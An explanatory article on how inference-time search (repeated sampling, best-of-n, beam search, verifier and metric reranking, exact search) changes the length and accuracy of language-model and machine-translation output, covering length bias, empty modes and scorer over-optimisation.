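# How inference-time search changes the length and reliability of a model's reasoning

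## How a language model's reasoning is sampled, scored and searched

Inference-time search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model after training. The system generates several whole or partial answers to one question and uses a score to choose which to keep. Machine translation systems worked this way in the 2010s, and developers now apply the same idea to mathematics, programming and software agents. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form in which the model produces a batch of candidate solutions and a scoring program picks the most promising one.

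Models tend to do better on problems with several stages when they write out intermediate work before answering. That text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and one segment of it, usually a line or a paragraph, is called a step. A search that chooses among answers also chooses among their traces, so features that raise the score become more common in the selected traces. Every such method therefore raises the questions of whether it changes the length of the reasoning and whether it changes how often, or in what way, the reasoning is wrong.

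### How a model writes and stops

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can differ.

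The vocabulary includes a stop token, which ends the text. Like any other token, it has some probability at every position, so the length of a trace is not fixed in advance.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, works through the sentence "she went home": multiply the probability of "she" at the start, of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of the stop token after all three. For a question x and a text y of T tokens:

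P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(stop | x, y₁ … y_T)

Each token's probability is below 1, so every added token lowers the product. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.015. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give about 0.107, seven times as much, even though each token is less probable. A shorter sequence does not always score higher, because the stop token's probability is also a factor and is very low in the middle of a sentence. But where an early stop is at all plausible, the shorter sequence tends to have the higher product.

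A common correction is length normalisation, which divides the logarithm of a text's probability by its number of tokens. Ranking texts by this average per token puts the forty-token text ahead again. The output with the highest unadjusted probability is called the model's mode.

### Sampling whole traces and choosing among them

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Suppose a model attempts this problem five times, and a verifier, a scorer built to estimate whether a solution is correct, rates each attempt between 0 and 1. The traces and scores in this table are invented.

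| Trace | Reasoning | Answer | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.85 |
| B | 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.80 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| D | 4 × 20 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| E | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 0.30 |

Drawing complete traces independently, with no selection on the way, is repeated sampling. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measure its success by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. If C of N samples for a problem are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

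1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

and the average over all problems estimates coverage at k samples. For the cookie problem with k = 2, three right answers out of five give 0.9. Trace E counts towards that figure, although it adds batches to dozens and lands on 6 by accident. Without E the figure is 0.7. A solution like E, which passes a check although its reasoning is wrong, is a false positive.

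Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even if no method can identify that sample. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the methods they tried for picking one final answer barely improved, with the largest gain being from 40.50% to 41.41%.

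Majority voting is the simplest of those methods. It returns the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In the table, the answer 6 wins with three votes, one of them from trace E. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 traces per problem from Google's PaLM-540B. Majority voting raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trace. Accuracy was 74.1% with length-normalised probabilities but 59.9% with the raw product of token probabilities. This is probably because raw products differ so much between short and long traces that a few short ones can decide the vote.

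Best-of-n draws n complete traces and returns the one with the highest score. On the table's five traces it returns C, whose answer, 3, is wrong. Weighted voting combines the two ideas by adding up the verifier scores of the traces that give each answer. The total is 1.95 for 6 and 0.90 for 3, so the right answer wins again. Cobbe and colleagues used best-of-n with n = 100 and a trained verifier, and on GSM8K it helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

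### Searching while the trace is still growing

Beam search compares candidates before they are complete. In the token-level form used in machine translation, the algorithm keeps a fixed number of partial texts, and this number is called the beam width. At each step, it extends every partial text by each token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of each extended text, and keeps only the most probable, up to the beam width. Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam width of one.

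Suppose a solution to the cookie problem can open with "4" (probability 0.5) or "Each" (0.4). After "4", the model gives "×" a probability of 0.5 and "+" 0.4. After "Each", it gives "batch" 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "4" and then "×", a sequence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Beam search with a width of two keeps both openings after the first step. After the second, it keeps "Each batch" (0.36) and "4 ×" (0.25) and drops "4 +" (0.20).

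The stop token gives short texts an advantage in beam search. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an algorithm in which a text that has reached its stop token can stay in the beam with a fixed score, while the scores of unfinished texts keep falling. A narrow beam often drops a short finished text at once, but a wide beam has room to keep it until the scores of the unfinished texts fall below its own. Neubig therefore warns that larger beams often come with a significant bias towards short sentences.

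According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search works better for tasks whose output length is fairly predictable, such as translation and summarisation, than for open-ended writing. Users of general-purpose models have largely moved to sampling. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) noted in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that OpenAI's widely used API did not support beam search.

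Beam search returned to reasoning in a different form, with steps in place of tokens and usually a verifier's score in place of the probability. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran step-level beam search as follows:

1. Sample N candidates for the opening step of the solution.
2. Score each candidate with a verifier and keep the best N/M.
3. Sample M continuations from each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
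4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed, then take a weighted vote among the final answers.

With N = 4 and M = 2, the opening steps for the cookie problem might be "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", "4 × 24 = 96", "4 × 12 = 48" and "4 + 2 = 6". If the verifier scores the first two highest, the search discards the others and samples two continuations of each step it kept. (Snell and colleagues call M the beam width, but the term usually means the number of partial solutions kept, N/M.) Best-of-n would have completed all four solutions, whereas here a mistaken score on one step can permanently remove a solution. Lookahead search is meant to reduce that risk. Before scoring a step, it generates up to k further steps and uses the verifier's score at the end of them.

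### What the scorers work from

Scorers differ in what they take as input and in when they deliver a score.

| Scorer | Input | When it scores |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | Question and text so far | After every token |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | Question and finished solution | Once, at the end |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Question and trace up to the current step | After every step |
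| Test suite or proof checker | Finished program or formal proof, without the reasoning behind it | Once, at the end |
| Prompted judge | Written criteria and an answer, or the record of an agent's run | Usually at the end |

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared ORMs and PRMs, which are both verifiers that learn from labelled examples. Their ORM learned from whole solutions that a program had marked right or wrong by the final answer alone, so a trace like E would have counted as a good solution. For the PRM, human labellers marked about 800,000 individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. The PRM outperformed the ORM in best-of-n selection at every n they tried, and with it they solved 78.2% of a set of 500 MATH problems.

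A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, but best-of-n needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are treated as independent. Each extra step lowers the product, so three steps at 0.95 give 0.86 and six give 0.74. Multiplying can therefore favour shorter solutions even when the PRM's scores for individual steps don't. Snell and colleagues used the last step's score instead because it worked best in their tests.

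The term PRM also covers two different estimates. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a step is correct. Snell and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model will reach the right answer from that step, using training targets they got by sampling completions from each step and checking the final answers. In the cookie problem, "16 × 12 = 192" is correct arithmetic that doesn't lead to the answer. A verifier that checks correctness may accept it, while an accurate estimate of eventual success would be low. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this distinction its main objection to guiding a search with ordinary correctness scores.

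The evidence available to a scorer also affects how well it picks runs. Sun and colleagues studied recorded agent runs on 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, choosing those where some of the five runs passed and others failed. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a method in which a general model scores the transcripts, picked a passing run in 24 of them. A system that used the same underlying model but could also inspect the resulting files and run its own checks succeeded in 30. That system can rank several runs equally, and a task counted as a success if any top-ranked run had passed, so ties may explain part of the gap.

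### Search errors and scorer errors

A search can return a bad trace because of a search error, where the procedure missed the highest-scoring output, or what Stahlberg and Byrne call a model error, where the highest-scoring output is itself bad. When a verifier supplies the score, "scorer error" is a more fitting name for the second kind. One can distinguish the two by scoring an output known to be good. If it scores higher than the output the search returned, the search missed it. If it scores lower, a more thorough search would not have helped.

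Best-of-n picks the wrong answer from the five cookie traces because the verifier gives the wrong trace C a score of 0.90 and the correct trace A only 0.85. If the model had drawn only A and B, the same verifier would have picked the right answer. A weak search can hide a scorer's errors, and a stronger search exposes them. Stahlberg and Byrne found an extreme case in translation, where the most probable output was often empty and ordinary beam search failed to find it.

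Cobbe and colleagues found the same problem in arithmetic. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved as they sampled up to about 400 solutions per question, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or started to drop.

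### Longer traces without search

A trace can also grow longer without any selection. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering, mark the end of the trace with a special token. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used this token to control the trace's length. They inserted it early to make the model stop reasoning and answer, or blocked it and appended the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In their example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three. Lengthening traces this way raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, a difference of two problems. Blocking the token too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

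This is sequential scaling, in which later text builds on earlier text. Repeated sampling is called parallel scaling. Researchers disagree about which makes better use of the same computation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that majority voting over as many as 64 samples did not match their lengthened traces, but the votes came from the base model, before its training on reasoning traces, so the comparison changed both the training and the scaling method. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared both approaches on the same reasoning models. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel traces were about 22% more accurate than a single trace extended by repeated prompts to keep thinking.

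Some systems combine longer output with search. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own answer several times in sequence, which lengthens the output but involves no search. They found that about 38% of correct answers turned into wrong ones at the next revision, so they added a search step, in which a vote or a verifier chooses among the revisions.

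## Machine translation, where wider search produced shorter and worse output

Until the mid-2010s, most machine translation systems were statistical. They assembled translations from words and phrases, using counts from large collections of translated text. They used beam search, and a wider beam usually improved their output, with diminishing returns. The neural systems that replaced them write a translation one token at a time, as language models do. These systems also used beam search, but wider beams often made their translations worse.

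Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width for eight language pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. In almost every case, quality rose to a peak and then fell as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Wider beams found more probable translations, but these were shorter, which Koehn and Knowles identified as the main cause of the decline. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, gave the problem its usual name, the beam search curse, and noted that researchers had widely observed it at widths above 5.

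Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, tried much wider beams. These are the results for their Russian–English system:

| Beam width | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 |

At a beam width of 1,000, 37.3% of the translations were empty, meaning that the stop token was the only token. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the BLEU score by more than 20 points on the whole test set, but by less than 2 on sentences of up to ten words. The English–French system was a partial exception. Its output was 3% too long at a width of 10, and its BLEU score rose slightly as wider beams shortened the output to the right length, then fell as they shortened it further.

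### Why an empty translation can outscore a good one

Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005, at the very start of a translation. Suppose also that there is a good 20-word translation whose words have an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.6. Leaving aside its own stop token, its total probability is

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.000037

or about 1 in 27,000. The empty translation is therefore about 14 times as probable as the good one. At the same average per word, a 14-word translation would still beat the empty one (0.00078), but a 15-word translation would lose to it (0.00047).

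Most sentences have many acceptable translations, and the model has to divide its probability among them, so an average of 0.6 doesn't indicate a poor translation. There is only one empty translation, so its probability isn't divided.

Murray and Chiang showed how a wider beam can favor an empty translation, using a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in pairs rowing. The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000, and ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens. A beam of 10 drops it immediately, but a beam of 1,000 keeps it. By the third token, the correct translation has become less probable than the empty one, and it stays lower.

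"Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation" attributes the shorter, worse output to label bias, a weakness of models whose next-token probabilities must add up to 1 at every position. If such a model gives too much probability to the beginning of a text, later tokens cannot correct the mistake. The paper's example is a simple system that translates the French "un hélicoptère" one word at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", the probability splits evenly between "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", which leaves 0.2 for each phrase. After "an", the only option is "autogyro", so "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4 and becomes the most probable translation. The stop token is an extreme case because nothing comes after it to divide or reduce its probability.

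Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, reject label bias as the explanation. In the strict sense, label bias affects models that must commit to part of the output before seeing all of the input, whereas a standard neural translation model has the whole source sentence available at every step. Eikema and Aziz argue that the fault lies at least partly in choosing the most probable translation (maximum a posteriori, or MAP, decoding). Their view implies that systems should stop searching for the highest-scoring translation, whereas Murray and Chiang's implies correcting the model's scores.

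### Finding the most probable translation exactly

Even a beam of 1,000 examines only a tiny part of the possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token translations than atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne nevertheless found a way to identify the single most probable translation, the model's mode, without listing all the others:

1. Run ordinary beam search and record the probability of the translation it returns. This is the first threshold.
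2. Starting from an empty text, try each token in the vocabulary as the next token, beginning with the stop token.
3. Multiply the probability of the text so far by the probability of the new token. If the result is below the threshold, discard the extended text and everything that could follow it.
4. Otherwise, extend that text further in the same way before trying the next alternative.
5. Whenever a finished translation beats the threshold, record it as the best so far and raise the threshold to its probability.
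6. When no unfinished texts remain, return the best translation recorded.

Step 3 can safely discard partial translations that score below the threshold because adding tokens can only lower their scores.

In the earlier example, beam search might find the good 20-word translation first, setting the threshold at its probability, 0.000037. The exact search tries the stop token first, finds the empty translation and raises the threshold to 0.0005. It then abandons the 20-word translation at the fifteenth word. Trying the stop token first doesn't change the final answer, but it often raises the threshold early, which saves a lot of computation.

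Stahlberg and Byrne ran this algorithm on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. A search error is a sentence for which the method missed the model's most probable translation.

| Search method | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
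| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search produced usable translations even though it missed the model's most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. In many of those cases, the most probable translation was empty. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and only reduced the share of misses to 53.6%. As expected, empty translations were most common for long sentences. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

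Three other models, with different designs, had the same fault. The best of them was a larger model that had a BLEU score of 31.7 under beam search, and its most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences. Better models may therefore have this fault less often, but a quarter of the test set is still a large share for a system strong enough to enter a translation competition.

### Correcting the length

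The most direct remedy is to set a minimum length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. The limit removed the empty translations, but the search still tended to return the shortest ones allowed.

They then ran exact search with the translation length fixed. These searches could take more than a day for a single sentence, so the results cover only 48.3% of the test set. When the length matched that of the beam-search translation, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. When it matched that of the human reference, the score rose to 37.9, although a working system would have no reference. Among translations of the same length, the most probable was therefore about as good as the one beam search found, which means that most of the loss in quality came from comparing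 translations of different lengths.

Length normalisation ranks translations by their average log-probability per token, which should make that comparison fairer. In the example, the empty translation contains only the stop token, so its average is the same as its total, −7.6. The 20-word translation has a total of −10.2, or −0.51 per word, so it ranks far higher. In Koehn and Knowles' tests, normalisation improved the best achievable quality for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths. In Murray and Chiang's Russian–English tests, normalisation raised the score at a width of 1,000 from 3.7 to 25.3, still a point below the 26.3 it achieved with narrower beams.

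Stahlberg and Byrne also combined length normalisation with exact search. They had to change the algorithm because adding a probable token can raise a translation's average score per token, so a weak partial translation may recover. For each possible length, they set a threshold equal to the total score a translation of that length would need to match the beam-search translation's average. The highest-scoring translations were then about the right length, but their BLEU score of 36.4 was lower than the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a width of 10.

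A word reward adds a fixed bonus, γ, for every word m in the translation:

score = log P(translation | source) + γ × m

In the example, any γ above 0.13 makes the 20-word translation score higher than the empty one. Murray and Chiang tuned γ on about 1,000 sentences for each system, raising it when the output was shorter than the reference and lowering it when longer. At a width of 1,000, this brought the Russian–English system to 25.7 BLEU, slightly better than length normalisation.

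The reward must be neither too small nor too large. Adding a word raises the score whenever the word's probability is above e^−γ, which is about 0.55 when γ is 0.6, so too large a reward produces padding. The right value also varies between systems and beam widths. For Russian–English, it fell from 0.716 at a width of 10 to 0.562 at 1,000. At a width of 10, it was 1.20 for French–English but 0.353 for English–French, although both systems had the same design and training data. Stahlberg and Byrne object that probability theory justifies neither correction, and that it would be better to remove the bias from the model itself.

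Length corrections also don't fix bad translations of normal length. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that an English–French system sometimes copied the English sentence instead of translating it. The share of copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam width of 20. The model had learned to copy from training data in which some "translations" were copies of the source sentence. A copy is unlikely to start, but once it has, each further word is probably easy to predict. A wide beam can keep the copy past its unlikely first words, and the finished copy can then score higher than the real translations.

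### Choosing the translation most like the others

Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate English to and from German, Nepali and Sinhala, then sampled translations from them instead of searching for the most probable translation. The samples matched the length of human translations fairly well, whereas beam search usually produced shorter text. Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty translation among 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2 empty translations on average.

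The most probable output may appear only about once in 1,000 samples if every other output is rarer. On the test data, 1,000 samples covered on average less than a tenth of the total probability for English and German, and less than a hundredth for the Nepali and Sinhala pairs. The most probable output can therefore be a poor summary of what the model has learned, and this could be true even of a perfect model.

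Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that selects the candidate most similar, on average, to the other translations the model might produce. The system draws S samples and chooses

ŷ = argmax over h of (1/S) × Σₛ u(yₛ, h)

where h is a candidate, yₛ is one of the samples and u is a measure of similarity. Suppose the samples are "she went home", "she went back home", "she returned home" and an empty text, and that similarity is the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer text. The average similarity to the other three is 0.47 for "she went home", 0.42 for "she went back home", 0.39 for "she returned home" and 0 for the empty text. The method returns "she went home", even if the empty text has the highest probability of the four. Majority voting over mathematical answers follows the same rule, with a similarity of 1 when two final answers match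 and 0 when they don't.

Eikema and Aziz scored translations with METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference translation. With 30 samples per sentence, minimum Bayes risk decoding beat beam search when translating from English into Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) and Sinhala (34.8 against 30.3). It was slightly worse in the opposite directions, and 2 to 3 points worse between English and German. They also used METEOR as the similarity measure when selecting translations, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 30 samples need about 900.

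The method avoids the empty mode, but its output depends on the similarity measure. For example, translations selected using BLEU can share its length bias.

### Reranking with learned quality metrics

Developers later replaced word-overlap measures with learned metrics, neural networks trained to predict how human raters would judge a translation. COMET and MetricX are two widely used families. Some versions compare the translation with a reference. Others, called quality estimation metrics, use only the source and the translation, so they can score the candidates in best-of-n selection. Learned metrics agree with human judgements better than BLEU does, but selecting for a high score also favours translations with errors that the metric doesn't detect.

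Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this decoding method to look for weaknesses in the metric COMET. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations between German and English and selected one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, measuring similarity with either COMET or word overlap. One German sentence said that a musician called Green had left a band in 1970, but the translation selected with COMET gave the year as 1980. In such cases, most of the 100 candidates had the right number, so the selection had favoured an error found in only a minority of them.

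A manual check of the numbers found genuine errors in 4.4% of cases with BLEU as the similarity function, 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version. Retraining COMET on additional synthetic data reduced the number errors but did not eliminate them, and beam search still reproduced numbers more reliably.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) showed in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that selecting with one metric and evaluating with another isn't enough to detect this kind of over-optimisation. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected among them with various metrics, and had human raters make professional-style error annotations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Selecting with MetricX reduced MetricX's estimate of the error from 1.58 to 0.66, and a different learned metric, XCOMET, also scored the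 selected translations higher than greedy output. When a single metric was used for selection, the human raters generally found no improvement over greedy decoding, and in four combinations of metric and language pair they found the translations significantly worse.

The losses were mostly in accuracy. In one Chinese passage, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET produced a fluent English version in which the seller does not have the item in stock. Two other metrics gave this version lower scores, which suggests that combining metrics could help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates under several metrics and selected the one with the best average rank. The best combination of metrics significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human evaluation, presumably because an error that one metric misses may still lower the score from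 another.

Earlier studies had found that human raters preferred translations selected with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older models made more fluency errors, which selection could remove. As models became more fluent, selection improved fluency less, and the loss of accuracy could outweigh that improvement. Only one person rated each translation, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

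In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found much larger benefits. They generated up to 1,024 translations per sentence with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and selected one with a quality estimation metric. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations out of 100. The average rating rose from 45.7 with one candidate to 62.2 with 1,024 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters), and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest (72 billion), slightly above the human reference at 73.5.

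These results conflict less with those of Kovacs and colleagues than they seem to. The single candidate in Tan and colleagues' comparison was a random sample, which is usually worse than greedy output, so part of the gain may come from undoing the harm of random sampling. The small models, which gained the most, also made more errors for selection to remove. The human evaluation covered only 50 passages per model.

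The same method failed badly for English–Icelandic, a pair for which the models had much less training data. In one example about prison oversight, the first candidate was mostly meaningless Icelandic-looking text and received a metric score of 0.30. The best of 256 candidates contained a long passage in Chinese and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. The Chinese text conveyed the meaning of the source quite well, so the high score probably reflected that meaning regardless of language. Scores on the other learned metrics that Tan and colleagues used for evaluation also rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while scores on simple overlap measures fell for every model except the largest.

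Learned metrics can also reintroduce a length bias. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, joined error-free translated passages together and found that all six metrics they tested scored the longer texts lower. Going from one passage to five lowered one MetricX version's score by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language. They traced this to training data with too few long, error-free examples. Training a version to predict errors per unit of length substantially reduced the penalty.

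Selection among candidates poses a different problem, since all of them translate the same source. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter translation higher half of the time. The MetricX version did so in 56.4% of cases when translating from English and 51.9% when translating into English. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to find errors, the figures were 40.6% from English and 42.2% into English. Replacing one scorer with another can therefore reverse the length bias. These preferences are modest compared with the empty translations of exact search, although selection from a large pool gives them more opportunities to affect the output.

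### Translation by models that reason or revise

Reasoning models can write a trace before they translate, but this seems to help general-purpose models little. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) compared translation from English into ten languages with and without thinking, and found that quality was similar but slightly better without it. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) also found that switching on explicit reasoning did not improve translation quality, and proposed training models on traces with a set structure for drafting and revising a translation.

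Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, varied the amount of reasoning across 12 models. General-purpose models typically improved a little when allowed about 100 tokens of reasoning, then barely changed up to 2,000. The researchers also inserted the word "wait" once when a model tried to stop reasoning, to make it continue, much as Muennighoff and colleagues had done in mathematics. This often added 100 to 200 tokens to the trace, but it lowered 55 of the 64 quality scores across eight models. Further work can catch errors in a mathematical trace, but a translation that is already adequate has less to correct, and more changes may make it worse.

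Training on literary translation changed the result. The trained models improved on similar text as their reasoning grew to about 500 tokens, after which both trace length and quality levelled off. On document-level literary translation outside their training data, they kept using extra tokens but did not improve consistently. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect of training for Qwen3.5 models. Training with reasoning made responses two to three times longer and raised COMET scores by 2 to 4 points. Models trained without reasoning also translated better when allowed to reason, but they used far more tokens than the models trained with it (19.85 million against 8.08 million for the 4-billion-parameter version) and scored slightly over a point lower.

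Reasoning is more useful when the model has a draft to correct. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to edit their own translations. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, editing without reasoning often left quality unchanged or made it worse, while 500 to 1,000 tokens of reasoning consistently improved it. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved its drafts without reasoning, and adding reasoning didn't improve them further.

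*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated revision with independent sampling. A model either produced 30 separate translations of a text, or translated it once and then received the same request for a better translation 29 times. A learned metric selected the best of the 30 in each case. Human annotators found the selected revisions from Qwen3-32B more fluent and better in style, but the selected independent translations were more accurate.

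Revision helps partly because the model can use its whole draft as context. On the first attempt, it has to translate the first sentence before it has translated the second. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by translating sentences in pairs, with each sentence appearing once in first position and once in second. Initial translations were worse in first position, but the gap largely closed after one revision.

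The loss of accuracy may come from earlier translations accumulating in the prompt and weakening the influence of the source text. When Wu and colleagues kept only the first translation and the most recent one in the prompt, the COMET score of the best of 30 revisions rose from 83.28 to 83.72, compared with 83.47 for independent sampling.

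## Exact search in general language models and why the most probable text can be empty

The most probable output can be empty outside translation too. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, applied Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to five models. Three were versions of LLaMA-7B, a general 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. The base version was trained only to continue text, while Alpaca and Guanaco were trained further on instructions or conversations. Yoshida and colleagues gave all three the same 1,000 instructions and found each model's most probable response to every instruction.

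| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | Writing the last sentence of a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Responding to instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Responding to instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Responding to instructions | 7.7% |

The LLaMA models are more than 20 times larger than the other two, but size alone did not solve the problem. Training on complete responses greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

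Users of these models would almost never see an empty response. The geometric mean of its probability across the prompts was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B, 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. For many prompts, the empty response was still more probable than any other single response.

The mode was empty more often for open-ended prompts. Alpaca's mode was empty for a question about how to start explaining mathematics to children, but not for "What is C++?". When base LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact, such as the name of Google's email service.

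The LLaMA models also had bad modes that were not empty. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was the text "<nooutput>", presumably a placeholder from its training data. Guanaco's mode was often a fragment of the prompt, such as "guitar" for "How should I learn guitar?" Base LLaMA's mode often repeated the whole prompt. For a request to list popular alternative bands of the 1980s and 1990s, Alpaca's mode was a numbered list that stopped after Nirvana.

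According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the non-empty modes of the fine-tuned models were usually high quality, but some were fluent and false. For example, Alpaca gave a probability of about 15% to one complete sentence naming "Apache" by the Shadows as the first British instrumental to top the US charts. The reference answer is "Telstar" by the Tornados.

### How a little noise can determine the mode

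Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose that an input has N good outputs, all equally likely, and that a fraction ε of the training examples are noise, drawn evenly from M bad outputs. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one a probability of ε/M. A bad output is therefore the mode when

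ε/M > (1 − ε)/N

which rearranges to

ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

The first example is a simple sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad ones. A bad translation becomes the mode only if noise makes up more than 1/(1 + 2), or one third, of the data.

The second example is writing an abstract for a scientific paper. There are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, as many as a writer could produce by choosing between two wordings 100 times independently. With 10 bad outputs, the threshold falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is noise, each bad output has a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Each bad output is then about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any one good abstract, although the good abstracts together have nearly all of the probability.

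Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and this kind of noise has low entropy because it is concentrated on a few texts, such as the empty text or an exact copy of the input.

The argument also explains why the most probable translation was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell with length. The number of good translations grows roughly exponentially with length, so the probability of each one falls much faster than that of the empty text.

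### Why sampling survives this noise

The chance of sampling a good output is the total probability of all the good outputs, even if each one is improbable. In the abstract example, a sampler would return a bad output once in a trillion draws, while exact search would return one every time.

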